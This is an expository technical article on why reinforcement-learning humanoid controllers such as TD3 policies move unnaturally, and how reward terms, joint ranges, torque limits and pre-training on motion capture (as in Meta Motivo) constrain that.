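# Unnatural motion in reward-maximising humanoid policies, and how control-space design and regularised pre-training constrain it

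## Simulated humanoids, rewards and what counts as unnatural motion

A simulated humanoid is a jointed, roughly human-shaped body in a physics simulator, a program that computes how objects move under gravity, contact and applied force. Animators use simulated humanoids as characters in films and games, and roboticists use them to train a controller before risking a real robot. A common way to train the controller is reinforcement learning, in which the designer writes a formula that scores how well the body does a task, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that scores highly.

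A policy that maximises reward often does so in a way the designer did not want. A humanoid rewarded for moving forward may skip sideways, fling its arms about or shake as it goes. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, met this problem while building Meta Motivo, a general-purpose humanoid controller from Meta. They gave their humanoid more natural joint ranges and motor controllers than earlier work had used, but found that policies optimised purely for reward could still move unnaturally. They relied on pre-training to limit the remaining unnatural motion, teaching the controller to stay close to recorded human movement before giving it any task. Judging what each measure achieves requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, some knowledge of the humanoid's body, and a more careful account of "unnatural"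 than the literature usually gives.

### Rewards, returns and training by trial and error

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step, the simulator supplies a state, a list of numbers that describes the body's posture and motion. The policy is the learned function, in practice a neural network, that maps the state to an action, a second list of numbers that controls the joints. The simulator then computes the next state and a reward, a number that scores the step. An episode is one run of this loop, from a starting pose to a cut-off.

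The algorithm maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. Tirinzoni and colleagues set it to 0.98 and let the policy act thirty times a second. A reward one second away therefore counts for about 55% of an immediate one, and a reward three seconds away for about 16%, so quick movement already has some advantage. The return is the algorithm's only definition of the task.

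Early in training, the policy's actions are close to random and the humanoid mostly falls over. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) describes a family of algorithms in which each update makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than expected, and less likely if it led to a lower one. TD3, which is used for the single-task comparisons with Meta Motivo, trains a second network to estimate the return that follows each action, then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. Neither method needs demonstrations, but both need a lot of practice. Tirinzoni and colleagues ran 50 copies of the simulation in parallel for a total of 30 million steps, or more than eleven days of simulated time.

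Their locomotion rewards are fairly typical. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. It is high when the body's horizontal speed is within a narrow band around a target, the direction of movement is correct relative to where the chest faces, and the head stays above a set height. Another term penalises large commands. An episode lasts 300 steps, or ten seconds, so the maximum undiscounted score is 300. The reward has no terms for arm swing, knee bend or left-right symmetry. It is therefore underspecified, meaning that many different behaviours satisfy it, including some its designer would immediately reject. A task-only policy is one trained from scratch solely to maximise such a reward, with no term for resembling human motion.

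### The SMPL humanoid

The humanoid in Meta Motivo follows the skeleton of SMPL, a standard digital model of the human body used in animation and computer vision. It has 24 rigid parts, of which 23 are actuated, meaning that a motor drives the joint connecting the part to its neighbour. The pelvis, which is the root of the skeleton, is not actuated, so the humanoid can travel only as a person does, by pushing some part of its body against the ground.

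The state contains 358 numbers: 70 for the pose of the body, 144 for the rotations of its parts, and 144 for their linear and angular velocities. All are relative to the direction the humanoid faces, so the policy receives the same state whether the humanoid walks north or east. The action contains 69 numbers, three for each of the 23 actuated parts. Each number specifies a target angle, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. At each joint, a PD controller, which behaves much like a spring with a damper, turns the target into a torque, or turning force.

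MuJoCo, a physics engine in wide use for this kind of research, does the rest. Any such engine solves some version of the equation of motion that Jiang, Van Wouwe and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Biologically Realistic Human Motion Using Joint Torque Actuation*, write as

M(q)q̈ + c(q, q̇) = τ + g(q) + Jᵀf.

The vector q holds the joint angles and the root's position, and q̇ and q̈ are its velocity and acceleration. M describes how the body's mass is distributed, c the forces that arise from its own rotation, τ the joint torques, g gravity, and the last term outside forces such as the push of the floor. Given the torques, the engine solves for the acceleration, assumes it stays constant for a very short time, moves the body accordingly and repeats. Meta Motivo's simulation does this 450 times a second and its policy acts at 30 Hz, so each action spans fifteen physics steps. The resulting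 motion approximates what a real body would do under those torques. The approximation is generally good, but it is worst when things happen fast.

### Motion capture and AMASS

Motion capture is the standard of comparison for simulated motion. Usually, cameras track small markers on an actor's body, and software reconstructs the skeleton's movement from the markers' paths. Laboratories have recorded motion this way for decades, but each used its own marker layout and skeleton model, so the recordings were hard to combine.

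AMASS, the Archive of Motion Capture as Surface Shapes, solved that problem by re-fitting old recordings to one body model. Mahmood, Ghorbani and colleagues (*AMASS*, 2019) fitted the SMPL model to 15 datasets recorded with 37 to 91 markers. The first stage of the fit uses twelve random frames of an actor to estimate the actor's body shape and where the markers sit on it. The second holds those fixed and finds the pose that best fits the markers in each frame, with a term that discourages jumps between frames. The resulting collection contains 11,451 motions from 346 people, totalling 42 hours, all described with the same parameters.

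Tirinzoni and colleagues used a subset that excludes motions involving objects, since a person stepping onto a box makes no sense without the box. This left 8,902 motions for training (about 29 hours) and 990 for testing (about 3 hours). Some show a few seconds of walking or running, while others show minutes of dancing or housework. The data are flawed because joints flicker, limbs pass through the body, and velocities are estimated from successive positions.

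A more basic limit is that the recordings contain positions and rotations but no forces. They show where a person's knee went but not how the muscles moved it, so a policy cannot simply copy motor commands from them.

### Early reports of the problem

Simple objectives had produced strange solutions before, including several of Karl Sims's evolved block creatures in 1994, but the current complaint about humanoids dates from 2017 and 2018. Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017), in *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, wrote that pure reinforcement learning with simple rewards gave "non-humanlike and overly stereotyped" movement. One of their humanoids, trained to move forwards from randomised starting poses, settled on a sideways skip. When they took the starting poses from motion capture and changed nothing else, the gait became visibly more natural, though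 still awkward. In the same month Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, rewarded a humanoid mainly for forward velocity on obstacle courses. It learned to jump gaps and weave between walls, often with gaits they called "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory". The gaits differed between training runs with identical settings, in some cases without affecting performance, as one would expect if the reward did not determine the gait. Peng, the lead author of *DeepMimic*, listed jitter, asymmetric gaits and excessive limb movement as the usual symptoms in *Towards a virtual stuntman* (2018), a general-audience article for Robohub. Both Merel's group and Peng's used recordings of human movement to address the problem.

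The finding about starting poses bears on Meta Motivo, where four in five episodes began from a state in the motion-capture data. This was also true for the task-only policies, whose motion could still look wrong despite the benefit of human starting poses.

### Four complaints under one word

The early reports group several different faults together. A viewer who calls a clip unnatural may mean any of four things, and a method that fixes one can leave the others in place.

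The mildest complaint is that a person could make the movement but would not. Merel's sideways skip is one example. A subtler one comes from *HuMBLE*, in which Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared walking controllers on Atlas R1, a full-size humanoid from Boston Dynamics. A controller trained without any human data followed commands well and kept its balance, but its arms and legs were less well coordinated than those of the version trained on human motion, and it lacked the same clear knee locking and heel-to-toe roll. They judged this by eye, but their general remark that controllers built for command tracking and robustness tend towards mechanical gaits agrees with nine years of earlier reports.

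Such a gait is physically and anatomically possible, so a limit on the body can remove it only by also removing movements that people do make. The missing information is how people usually choose to move when this task is their only concern, which varies by task. A handstand would be unnatural for someone waiting for a bus, but Meta Motivo's handstand reward requires one. The designer has to add information about these preferences, either as extra terms in the reward or as examples of human movement.

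A second complaint is that simulated humanoids can move with more than human strength or speed. Each simulated joint is a motor that delivers any torque its settings allow. Jiang and colleagues point out that simulations usually cap each joint's torque at a constant value, whereas a person's limit varies with the joint's angle and speed. It also depends on what neighbouring joints are doing, because one muscle often spans several joints. For example, the greatest force a shoulder can produce depends on where the hand is. They count a set of torques as humanly possible only if muscles activated somewhere between fully slack and fully tense could produce it in the body's current position and motion.

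Whether a motion requires more strength than a person has is a matter of fact rather than taste, and the direct remedy is a better model of strength. A character can follow a plausible path using torques that no person could generate, and a viewer could not tell this from the video.

Some movement is impossible for any real body because it exploits an error in the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve artificial creatures, describes several examples. Sims's simulator used a crude method of stepping forward in time, whose errors grew when parts moved quickly. Swimmers evolved that twitched small body parts and drew propulsion from these errors. In a later project by Cheney and colleagues, the simulator took coarser time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Tiny creatures evolved whose lowest cells sank into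 the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed the cells out, giving the creatures free energy that they used to move.

The researchers patched the simulators, which is the right response. A penalty or a strength limit might make such a trick less rewarding, but later searches could still exploit the false physics. In another case from the same collection, Sims rewarded creatures for average speed over the ground and got tall, rigid towers that toppled over. Falling is physically realistic, so the fault lay in the test, and Sims fixed it by letting each creature settle before measuring its movement. Both kinds of creature scored highly without doing what Sims intended, so one has to look at how each one moved to know whether to correct the physics or the objective.

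The last complaint, that the movement would damage a robot, has little to do with appearance. *Olaf* (2025) describes a physical robot built as an animated character. The motor that tilts its neck reached 100 °C within 40 seconds under a policy trained without a heat penalty, and the researchers stopped the test to save the motor. *FALCON* (2025) reports a humanoid whose wrists overheated when it carried more than 2 kg in each hand, although the same policy carried over 3 kg in a simulator that modelled torque limits but not temperature. People routinely hold up their heads and carry shopping, so a comparison with human motion would not have revealed either problem.

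Jitter is a worse fault on hardware than on a screen. In *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025), a real robot whose policy had trained without a smoothness term oscillated in every test scene and often failed to get up. The small humanoid in *SONIC-K1* (2026) shook its legs on steps and turns. Its developers suspected the training simulation, which allowed 112 newton-metres of torque at the knee, compared with the manufacturer's deployment limit of 40, and had no delay between command and movement. The remedies for this kind of jitter come from the specifications and bench tests of the particular robot.

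Meta Motivo exists only in simulation, so the fourth complaint does not apply. The new joint ranges and torque limits address the second at least roughly, though fixed limits only approximate human strength. They also have some bearing on the third. Tirinzoni and colleagues say that the looser and stronger bodies of earlier work often made the simulation unstable during training, and that theirs is more stable. They also say that the limits do not make movement natural, citing the policies optimised purely by reward. Most of what remains is presumably the first complaint, movement that the body permits and that earns reward but that a person would not choose.

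## Finding out why the reward favours fast or strange movement

When a trained humanoid moves oddly, the cause may be the reward, the rules of the simulation or the training. Each needs a different fix, and a video rarely shows which one is responsible. Recordings of the policy's commands, joint angles, speeds and ground contacts are better evidence, as is a comparison of the policy's score with that of a more natural motion.

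When making these recordings, the designer should turn off exploration noise, which is random variation that the learning algorithm adds to the commands so that the policy tries new actions. For the policies that Tirinzoni and colleagues trained, this noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 on commands that range from −1 to 1. Its effects can be mistaken for learned behaviour. Bora (2026) found this in *Beyond Reward Hacking* while teaching a simulated humanoid to lift one foot. During training, the logged foot height reached 61–69% of its target, but with the noise off the policy did not lift the foot at all. Random variation of about 40° in the ankle commands had been tipping the weight-bearing foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass.

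### What the formula leaves free

Tirinzoni and colleagues wrote a few rewards in the loose way that a person might describe a task. The one for running is

r = 1 if vₓ² + vᵧ² > 2, and r = 0 otherwise,

where vₓ and vᵧ are the two horizontal components of velocity. If the units are metres per second, the humanoid earns full reward whenever its speed exceeds √2, or about 1.4 m/s. That is a brisk walk, so the formula does not even require running.

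The reward doesn't specify a direction of travel, so the humanoid may go forwards, backwards, sideways or in circles. It doesn't specify a posture either, so a crouch, a scramble on all fours or a roll would all count. The arms can hang, swing or flail. The legs need not alternate, and one can do most of the pushing. Large commands aren't penalised. Speeds above the 1.4 m/s threshold earn nothing extra but aren't penalised either, and keeping a margin can help because the policy loses a full point at every step on which it drops below the threshold.

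The simplest check for this kind of underspecification is to retrain with different random seeds. If the returns are similar but the gaits differ, the reward does not determine the gait. Heess's group saw this pattern in 2017. A designer can also check on paper by asking, for each body part, whether changing its position or movement would alter the reward if everything else stayed the same. For the "run" reward, the answer is no for the elbows, neck, wrists and trunk tilt.

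Adding the missing terms to the reward constrains only the quantities they measure. Tirinzoni and colleagues combined a reward for moving forward at medium speed with nine rewards for arm position, such as keeping both hands at medium height. On these tasks, TD3 still scored higher than Meta Motivo on average, at 181 against 133, and still moved unnaturally.

Underspecification explains why an odd gait can score well, but not why training should end in a fast or extreme gait when the reward also permits a moderate one. Usually some small incentive, often one the designer did not know about, favours the fast or extreme one.

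### Joints and speeds that drift

Bora's paper includes a short argument about joints whose angles appear in no reward term. The angle q of such a joint still affects the return indirectly, for instance by shifting the body's weight and making balance slightly easier. Call this effect g(q). If g rises steadily across the joint's range, the best angle is the upper limit, and if it falls steadily, the lower limit. This is true however small the effect is, because nothing opposes it until the joint reaches its stop.

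A quadratic penalty changes this. With −μ(q − q₀)² added to the objective, where q₀ is a resting angle and μ sets the strength of the penalty, the slope of the total becomes

g′(q) − 2μ(q − q₀).

If g has a constant slope, the total peaks at q = q₀ + g′/(2μ). A weak indirect effect then moves the joint slightly from rest instead of all the way to its limit. The joint stays off the upper limit as long as g′ is smaller than 2μ(q_max − q₀).

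Bora saw this happen at the waist. The robot was a simulated humanoid, 1.91 m tall and weighing 69 kg, with a policy that controlled ten leg joints and the rotation of the waist. For training on rough ground, Bora removed the penalty on waist rotation, because the settings came from another robot that turns with its hips. The waist then stayed at its 45° limit on every step. This policy had better logged statistics than a corrected one, with a reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and falls in 2.8% of episodes against 5.3%. The two rewards are not strictly comparable, since the corrected version has a term for the waist, but the fall rates suggest that the twisted posture helped with balance. This is one training run in one simulation, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to other robots, though the argument about slopes does not depend on it.

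Averages easily hide such a fault. In a later stage of the same project, the hip that was supposed to lift a leg missed its target by 59° (about 1.03 radians). The logged error was only 0.06–0.07 radians because it was averaged over ten joints and the whole motion. A miss of 1.03 radians in one of ten joints, lasting 30% of the time, adds only 0.03 radians to that average. A separate histogram of angles for each joint is therefore more useful. A tall spike at either end of the range shows that the joint has drifted to its limit.

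Bora's final fix was to give the policy a target waist angle and reward it for matching that angle. The target is zero half the time and otherwise up to 0.7 radians (40°) in either direction. Where the commands are target joint angles, as in Meta Motivo, penalising large commands has a similar effect because it draws each joint towards the angle that corresponds to a command of zero.

Speed can drift in much the same way, even when the reward includes a speed term. Many walking rewards score the match between commanded velocity c and actual velocity v with a bell-shaped curve, exp(−|c − v|²/σ²). The curve is smooth and bounded, which helps learning, but it is flat at the top. When the command is to stand still, drifting at a small speed v lowers the reward by only about v²/σ². With Bora's value of σ = 0.5 m/s, a drift of 0.05 m/s lowers it by 1%, and a drift of 0.2 m/s by 15%. Any benefit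 of drifting that grows in proportion to speed will outweigh this loss near zero. For example, a humanoid may balance more easily while stepping slightly forward than while standing still. Bora's policy crept forward every time it was commanded to stand.

To stop the drift, Bora added a penalty proportional to |v|, with a weight of 1.5, that applies only when the command is zero. The penalty's slope stays constant right down to v = 0, so standing still becomes a local optimum as long as the benefit of drifting rises less steeply. Measured drift fell to 0.01–0.04 m/s. A designer can check another policy for creep by commanding it to stand and plotting how far it travels. Meta Motivo's standing tasks use the locomotion reward with the target speed set to zero, so a slow drift inside the accepted band of speeds presumably goes unpenalised.

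### Discounting and haste

Discounting gives a more general incentive for speed. Suppose that a humanoid earns nothing until it reaches some condition, such as a target pose, and then earns 1 at every step. If it arrives at step T, its discounted return is

γᵀ + γᵀ⁺¹ + γᵀ⁺² + … = γᵀ/(1 − γ).

With Meta Motivo's settings, arriving 15 steps (half a second) sooner multiplies this return by 0.98⁻¹⁵, or about 1.35, no matter when the humanoid would otherwise have arrived. Rewards at the end of a 300-step episode have a weight of about 0.2%, so the cut-off hardly changes the result if the humanoid arrives early in the episode.

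The published scores are undiscounted, so arriving 15 steps sooner adds at most 15 points out of 300, or 5%. The training objective therefore rewards arriving early much more than the evaluation does.

The difference between the discounted return and the undiscounted sum matters when moving faster leads to a worse pose. A careful movement might reach the pose at step 45 and then earn the full reward, while a lunge gets there at step 30 but leaves the body slightly off balance. From then on, the lunge needs to earn only 74% of the full reward to match the careful movement's discounted return, but 94% to match its undiscounted sum. A policy that is optimal in training may therefore end in a permanently worse pose because it gets there half a second sooner.

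Results on reaching target poses are consistent with this. After watching the motions, Tirinzoni and colleagues reported that TD3 tended to reach the goal faster but with lower-quality movement. Their proximity score, which gives some idea of the speed, awards up to 1 for each step on which the body is close to the target pose and averages over the episode. TD3 scored 0.97 for lying face down. The missing 3% is equivalent to nine steps, so getting from the starting pose to the floor lost the humanoid only about 0.3 seconds' worth of score. Although the score gives partial credit for being near the pose, and some episodes start with the body already falling, this leaves little time to lie down the way a person would.

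The discount factor cannot be the whole explanation. Meta Motivo's pre-training used the same value and produced less hurried movement, so other terms in the training can outweigh the incentive to hurry. Discounting also explains little about a steady run, because once the humanoid is up to speed it earns the same reward at every step and has nothing more to gain by hurrying. Haste caused by discounting shows up as high joint speeds in the first second or so, followed by relative calm. If the motion is just as violent eight seconds in, discounting is probably not the cause.

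A direct check is to retrain with a larger discount factor. At γ = 0.99, arriving 15 steps sooner is worth 16% instead of 35%. But the algorithm then has to estimate rewards further into the future, which usually makes learning harder. The discount factor also applies per step rather than per second, so changing the control rate changes the incentive. Bora used 0.99 with 50 actions a second, so arriving half a second sooner is worth 29%, not far from the figure for Meta Motivo.

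### Commands at their limits

Some policies switch between the largest and smallest commands available. Engineers call this bang-bang control, and mathematicians showed in the 1950s that it is optimal for many problems where the goal is to finish in the least time. An ordinary reward can also lead to it if it doesn't penalise large commands.

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, set out the reasoning for a system whose state s changes according to

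ṡ = f(s) + g(s)a, with −1 ≤ a ≤ 1.

Here a is the command, f describes how the body would move with a command of zero, and g describes how strongly the command affects it. The goal is to maximise the total over time of r(s) − c(a), a reward for the state minus a cost for the command. According to a standard result in optimal control, the best command at each moment is the one that maximises

ka − c(a),

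where k is the future reward to be gained per unit of extra command at that moment. What the policy should do depends on the cost:

- With no cost, the expression is ka, a straight line. A straight line over an interval is highest at one end, so the best command is +1 when k is positive and −1 when k is negative. A tiny k leads to the same full-strength command as a large one.
- With a cost of |a|, the best command is zero when k lies between −1 and 1, and an extreme otherwise.
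- With a cost of a², the best command is k/2, up to the limit. Small benefits then lead to small commands.

The argument holds only if the command enters the equation of motion linearly. A joint torque enters linearly. So does a target angle given to a PD controller, as long as the resulting torque stays within its limit, because the torque is proportional to the difference between the target and the current angle.

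Seyde and colleagues then tested how far this holds for learned policies. Using four learning algorithms and a standard set of simulated bodies, they replaced the usual policy with one that could output only −1 or +1 for each joint. On most tasks, the restricted policy scored about as well as the original. They also recorded the commands of ordinary policies over 1,000 steps. These policies could output any value in the range but often output the extremes, especially when controlling a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robotic finger.

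The humanoid was a partial exception. When the researchers trained extremes-only policies to copy ordinary ones, the copies performed well on every body except the humanoid. The humanoid's walking reward was one of only two in the set that penalised large commands, which fits the theory, but keeping a humanoid upright may also need finer control. The results therefore do not show that humanoids in general can be controlled with extreme commands alone.

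When Seyde and colleagues penalised the square of each command and the change from one command to the next, the commands for the walker and the four-legged robot became smaller and smoother, as the theory predicts. However, the gaits were only slightly more robust to sensor faults, and the four-legged robot scored lower on the original reward. In other tests, where the reward was rare and the penalty was large, ordinary policies learned to keep their commands small before they had found any reward, and their return settled at zero. The extremes-only policy solved the same tasks because it could not make its commands smaller and so kept exploring.

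These experiments are from 2021, and penalties on commands are now routine. Tirinzoni and colleagues describe theirs as a common way to stop policies from learning rapid, unnatural movements. But the "run" reward has no such penalty, and a penalty that is too small only partly prevents these movements.

In a histogram of commands, bang-bang control appears as two spikes, one at each limit. It is hard to detect on video because the inertia of the limbs smooths out the switching, so commands that alternate between full strength in both directions can produce a fairly ordinary gait. Plotting the commands alongside the joint angles helps distinguish bang-bang control from Bora's case, where the waist angle did not move at all. Under bang-bang control, the commands jump about while the joint may never come near its limit.

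### Rules missing from the simulation

Sometimes the reward is reasonable, and the odd behaviour arises because the simulation lacks a rule. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from Batra and colleagues' work on humanoid walking. Many walking tasks end the episode when the torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time, since a fallen humanoid would mostly thrash about on the floor. It also makes learning easier, because the thrashing no longer lowers the estimated value of the good steps before it.

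Batra and colleagues were collecting as many different gaits as they could, and sorted them by the fraction of time each foot spent on the ground. They assumed that a walking robot could not score zero for both feet. When they removed the height rule, the humanoid immediately dropped to the floor and pushed itself along using its hips, torso and hands, keeping both feet off the ground almost all the time.

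The case shows that the reward and the physics both allowed sliding, and that only the height rule had prevented it. It does not show that sliding scores better than walking, because the algorithm looks for variety as well as reward. A rule that ends the episode works like a severe penalty because it cancels all future reward, but a designer who reads only the reward formula will miss it because it does not appear there.

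The "run" reward is vulnerable to the same problem. Episodes in Meta Motivo have a fixed length, and some start with the body falling, so going to the ground does not end an episode. The ordinary locomotion rewards compensate by requiring a minimum head height. The "run" reward has no such requirement, so it does not rule out sliding on the hips at 1.4 m/s, if the body can do that.

A simulation's rules also include how a body can apply force. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which players moved by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they were touching the ground. Some learned to climb onto a box and "surf" on it over the other team's walls. The humanoid in Meta Motivo cannot do this because it has to push against something to move.

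The most useful record for finding missing rules is which body parts touch the ground and for how long. For walking or running, contact by anything other than the feet is worth checking. The designer should also list every condition that ends or resets an episode and consider what the policy could do without it. If a strange gait appears only after such a condition changes, the designer can fix it by restoring the condition or adding an equivalent term to the reward.

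### Testing whether the odd motion scores best

All of these explanations assume that the policy is good at maximising its reward, but it may not be. Training can settle on a poor solution because every small change lowers the score, even though a very different motion would score higher. In that case the reward may be fine, and rewriting it could make the problem worse.

Scoring a natural motion under the same reward, with the same starting states and episode length, helps show whether an odd motion comes from the reward or from training. If the natural motion scores higher, training got stuck on a worse solution. If the two scores are about equal, the reward does not distinguish between the motions. If the natural motion scores lower, that suggests the reward favours the odd one, but the evidence is weaker than in the other two cases because a different natural motion might have scored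 better.

Tirinzoni and colleagues report scores that allow a rough version of this test. Meta Motivo stands in for natural motion because its pre-training keeps it close to human recordings. The comparison favours TD3, because each TD3 score is the best of five training runs, while each Meta Motivo score is the average of five.

| Type of task | TD3 | Meta Motivo | Mean ratio per task |
|---|---|---|---|
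| Locomotion, head high | 251 | 219 | 0.87 |
| Sitting, crouching, lying, splits | 275 | 194 | 0.71 |
| Standing with arms in set positions | 267 | 153 | 0.57 |
| Crawling | 211 | 75 | 0.48 |
| Handstand | 251 | 41 | 0.16 |

TD3 outscores Meta Motivo on nearly every task, but on one of the eight crawling tasks Meta Motivo scored 1.32 times as much as TD3, with a standard deviation of 0.30 between runs. This appears to be the task of holding a face-down crawling position with the spine at a height of 0.4 and a target speed of zero. If so, the best of five TD3 runs missed a better solution, and the reward did not require whatever was odd about TD3's pose.

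Results on the neighbouring task, with the spine at 0.5, support the same conclusion. TD3 scored only 146 for staying still in that position, but 292 for crawling at the same height with a target speed of 2. Holding a crawling pose is unlikely to be that much harder than crawling quickly, so training probably got stuck on the stationary task too. Meta Motivo averaged 131 on the stationary version, with a standard deviation of 65, so some of its runs may well have beaten TD3.

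The ranking also reverses slightly when the task is to stand with both hands low, as people usually do, with Meta Motivo scoring 270 and TD3 265. The most natural pose scores as well as any other under this reward, so a designer who saw TD3 do something stranger would have little reason to blame the formula.

Locomotion is the more typical case. TD3 scored 251 and Meta Motivo 219. A third method, which tested 256 candidate plans at a time in the real simulator with full knowledge of the reward, reached 255. TD3 therefore came close to the best score obtained, and there is no sign that it got stuck on a poor solution. These rewards do seem to favour less human-like motion.

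But part of the gap between Meta Motivo's scores and TD3's comes from failed tasks rather than more natural movement. Meta Motivo has to infer each task from the reward without any further training, and it sometimes fails. It scored 41 on the handstand because it didn't do a handstand. When Tirinzoni and colleagues trained a larger version, with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million, its score across all tasks rose from 61% of TD3's to 72%, so some of the original shortfall was due to a lack of capacity.

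Scoring recordings of real people at least partly avoids this difficulty. The terms for speed, direction and height depend only on the body's motion, so a designer can compute them from motion capture. The penalty on commands is harder to compute, because a recording contains no commands. The person in the recording also has to be doing the same task. Someone walking at 1.2 m/s will score badly on a reward for moving at 2 m/s, even if their gait is natural.

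A more demanding test is to take a policy that already moves naturally and keep training it on the task reward alone. If the return rises while the motion becomes stranger, the reward favours the strange motion, and the designer has to change the reward, limit the body or use human data. If the motion stays natural and the policy scores at least as well as the one that moved oddly, the problem was in the earlier training. Better starting poses may then be enough to fix it, as they largely were for the sideways skip that Merel's group found.

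## Setting joint ranges and strength limits

A designer can prevent some unnatural motion without changing the reward by limiting what the body can do. A joint range limits how far a joint can bend, and a torque limit caps how hard its motor can turn it. Both apply to every task, which saves work but can also block motion that some tasks need. For example, a knee torque limit low enough to stop a humanoid from leaping out of a chair also stops it from jumping when a task requires it.

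### How a simulator enforces a joint range

In MuJoCo, the end of a joint's range behaves like a very firm cushion. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's manual, defines a distance r from the joint's current angle to the nearer end of its range. This distance is positive inside the range, zero at the end and negative beyond it. When r falls below a set margin, the engine adds a constraint with a target acceleration of the form

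a = −kr − bṙ,

where k is a stiffness and b a damping constant. This is the equation of a spring with a damper. Beyond the end of the range r is negative, so the term −kr pushes the joint back inside. The constraint can only push inwards, so it never holds a joint that is moving away from the stop.

The engine then finds the acceleration that best balances this target against the motion the body would have without the constraint. Because the result is a compromise, a motor that pushes steadily against the stop can hold the joint slightly past it. MuJoCo does not allow a perfectly hard stop, but a designer can make the stop stiff enough that the difference hardly matters.

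The range has no effect away from its ends. *Rigid constraint model*, in the manual for another simulator, Genesis, states that no constraint exists while a joint is inside its range. A range therefore prevents an elbow from bending backwards, but not from straightening from fully bent in a twentieth of a second.

A range also does not prevent a joint from resting on its limit, as the waist of Bora's robot did. The stop at the limit supplies the force that holds the joint there, so the motor does not have to. Whether this looks unnatural depends on the joint and the task, since people stand with their knees nearly straight for much the same reason.

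### What a torque limit does to speed

A torque limit caps the motor's output. According to the comments in Debian's copy of the MuJoCo source file *MjActuator.cs*, the engine can clamp each motor's force to a set range while the simulation runs. If a controller requests 200 newton-metres (Nm) at a knee with a limit of 80 Nm, the motor applies 80 Nm. A separate setting clamps the command. When the command is a target angle, this setting limits that angle directly and the motor's force only indirectly.

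Less torque means less acceleration, and so less speed, but the effect on speed is weaker than one might expect. Suppose that a joint has to turn through an angle θ, starting and finishing at rest. Ignoring gravity and the rest of the body, the quickest way is to accelerate at full torque for half the distance and brake at full torque for the other half. This takes

T = 2√(Iθ/τ),

where I is the inertia of the moving part and τ the torque limit. Halving the limit makes the quickest movement only 41% longer. Making it five times longer would require a limit 25 times lower, and the body would then collapse under its own weight, because the torque needed to hold a limb up against gravity is the same at any speed. A torque limit can therefore rule out leaps, but it can't make a humanoid move at a leisurely pace.

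Strength limits need to be much lower at the wrists than at the hips, because small parts of the body have so little inertia. A hand might weigh 0.4 kg, with its mass about 8 cm from the wrist. A torque of 20 Nm, which is modest for an ankle, would change that hand's speed by nearly 1,000° per second in a single physics step of 1/450 of a second. Changes this large also make the simulation less accurate.

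Lower strength limits still allow odd movements that need little strength, such as a sideways skip. They also allow bang-bang control, which then alternates between the lower extremes.

### The body in Meta Motivo

Tirinzoni and colleagues built their humanoid on an existing MuJoCo version of the SMPL body. Earlier bodies had unconstrained joints and over-strong motors because researchers wanted a policy that could match any recorded motion perfectly, including recordings with flickering joints that only an implausible body could follow. They would then freeze that policy and use it as a store of movements for a second policy that learned the task. The extra freedom does limited harm when a policy is trained to match recordings, because the recording determines where each joint should go. A policy trained on a reward alone has no such guide and can use all of that freedom to increase its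 reward.

Tirinzoni and colleagues objected to this approach because training was unstable and because it relied on motion tracking as the only way of obtaining behaviours. For their own simulated body, they started with the settings of the CMU humanoid in dm_control, a widely used package of simulated bodies and tasks. They then revised the settings over several rounds by looking at the results, so the final values reflect their judgement of what looked right.

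The stricter limits seem to have made few of the recorded motions impossible for the body to reproduce. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained PHC, a motion-tracking algorithm, separately on each recording. For 94% of the recordings, it stayed within a set distance of the motion from beginning to end. The limits can explain at most the remaining 6%, and some of those failures probably came from faults in the recordings or from the training.

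The benefit of the new limits is harder to measure, because none of the ablations (experiments that remove or change one component at a time) by Tirinzoni and colleagues varies the joint ranges or torque limits. They vary parts of the pre-training, such as the pull towards human motion, the amount of motion data and the size of the network. TD3 also trained in the new body, so its results show that unnatural motion still occurs under the new limits, but not how much of it the limits removed. Measuring that would require training TD3 on the same rewards in the old body and comparing the motions. The claim that the new body gives more stability and a more reasonable control space is plausible for the reasons above, but it rests on the researchers' experience rather than on such a test.

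### Learning to get up with less and less strength

A series of studies at the University of British Columbia provides better evidence on torque limits. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) describes experiments in which Farzad Abdolhosseini multiplied characters' default torque limits by factors between 0.6 and 1.6. Stronger characters earned higher rewards. Weaker ones were more likely to get stuck on a poor solution, and below a certain strength they didn't learn to walk. But high limits tend to produce unnatural behaviour, so Reda and colleagues suggested a curriculum, a training schedule that becomes harder in stages. The character would start strong, find a good way of moving, and then have to adapt as its strength fell.

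Tao, Gou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Get Up*, tried this on a humanoid that had to stand up from the floor. In each episode the humanoid fell limply from 1.5 m in a random pose, and the policy took over once it was lying on the ground. The reward was the product of four terms, for a high head, an upright torso, little horizontal movement and feet not too far apart. They added the last term because people found getting up with the feet wide apart unnatural. They used no human recordings, and the reward had no term for effort.

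The humanoid was about 1.5 m tall and weighed 38.3 kg. Its torque limits came from published values for people, scaled to the weight of the body parts. Some of its settings were as follows, with angles measured from the model's reference pose:

| Joint | Torque limit | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Hip, main axis | 120 Nm | −110° to 20° |
| Knee | 80 Nm | −160° to 2° |
| Waist, main axis | 40 Nm | −75° to 30° |
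| Elbow | 40 Nm | −90° to 50° |
| Ankle, main axis | 20 Nm | −20° to 45° |

With these limits, the policy learned to get up, but in an abrupt and highly dynamic way, even though the "strong" character was only about as strong as a person. People usually get up with strength to spare, so limits set at a human maximum still allow movements that hardly anyone would choose.

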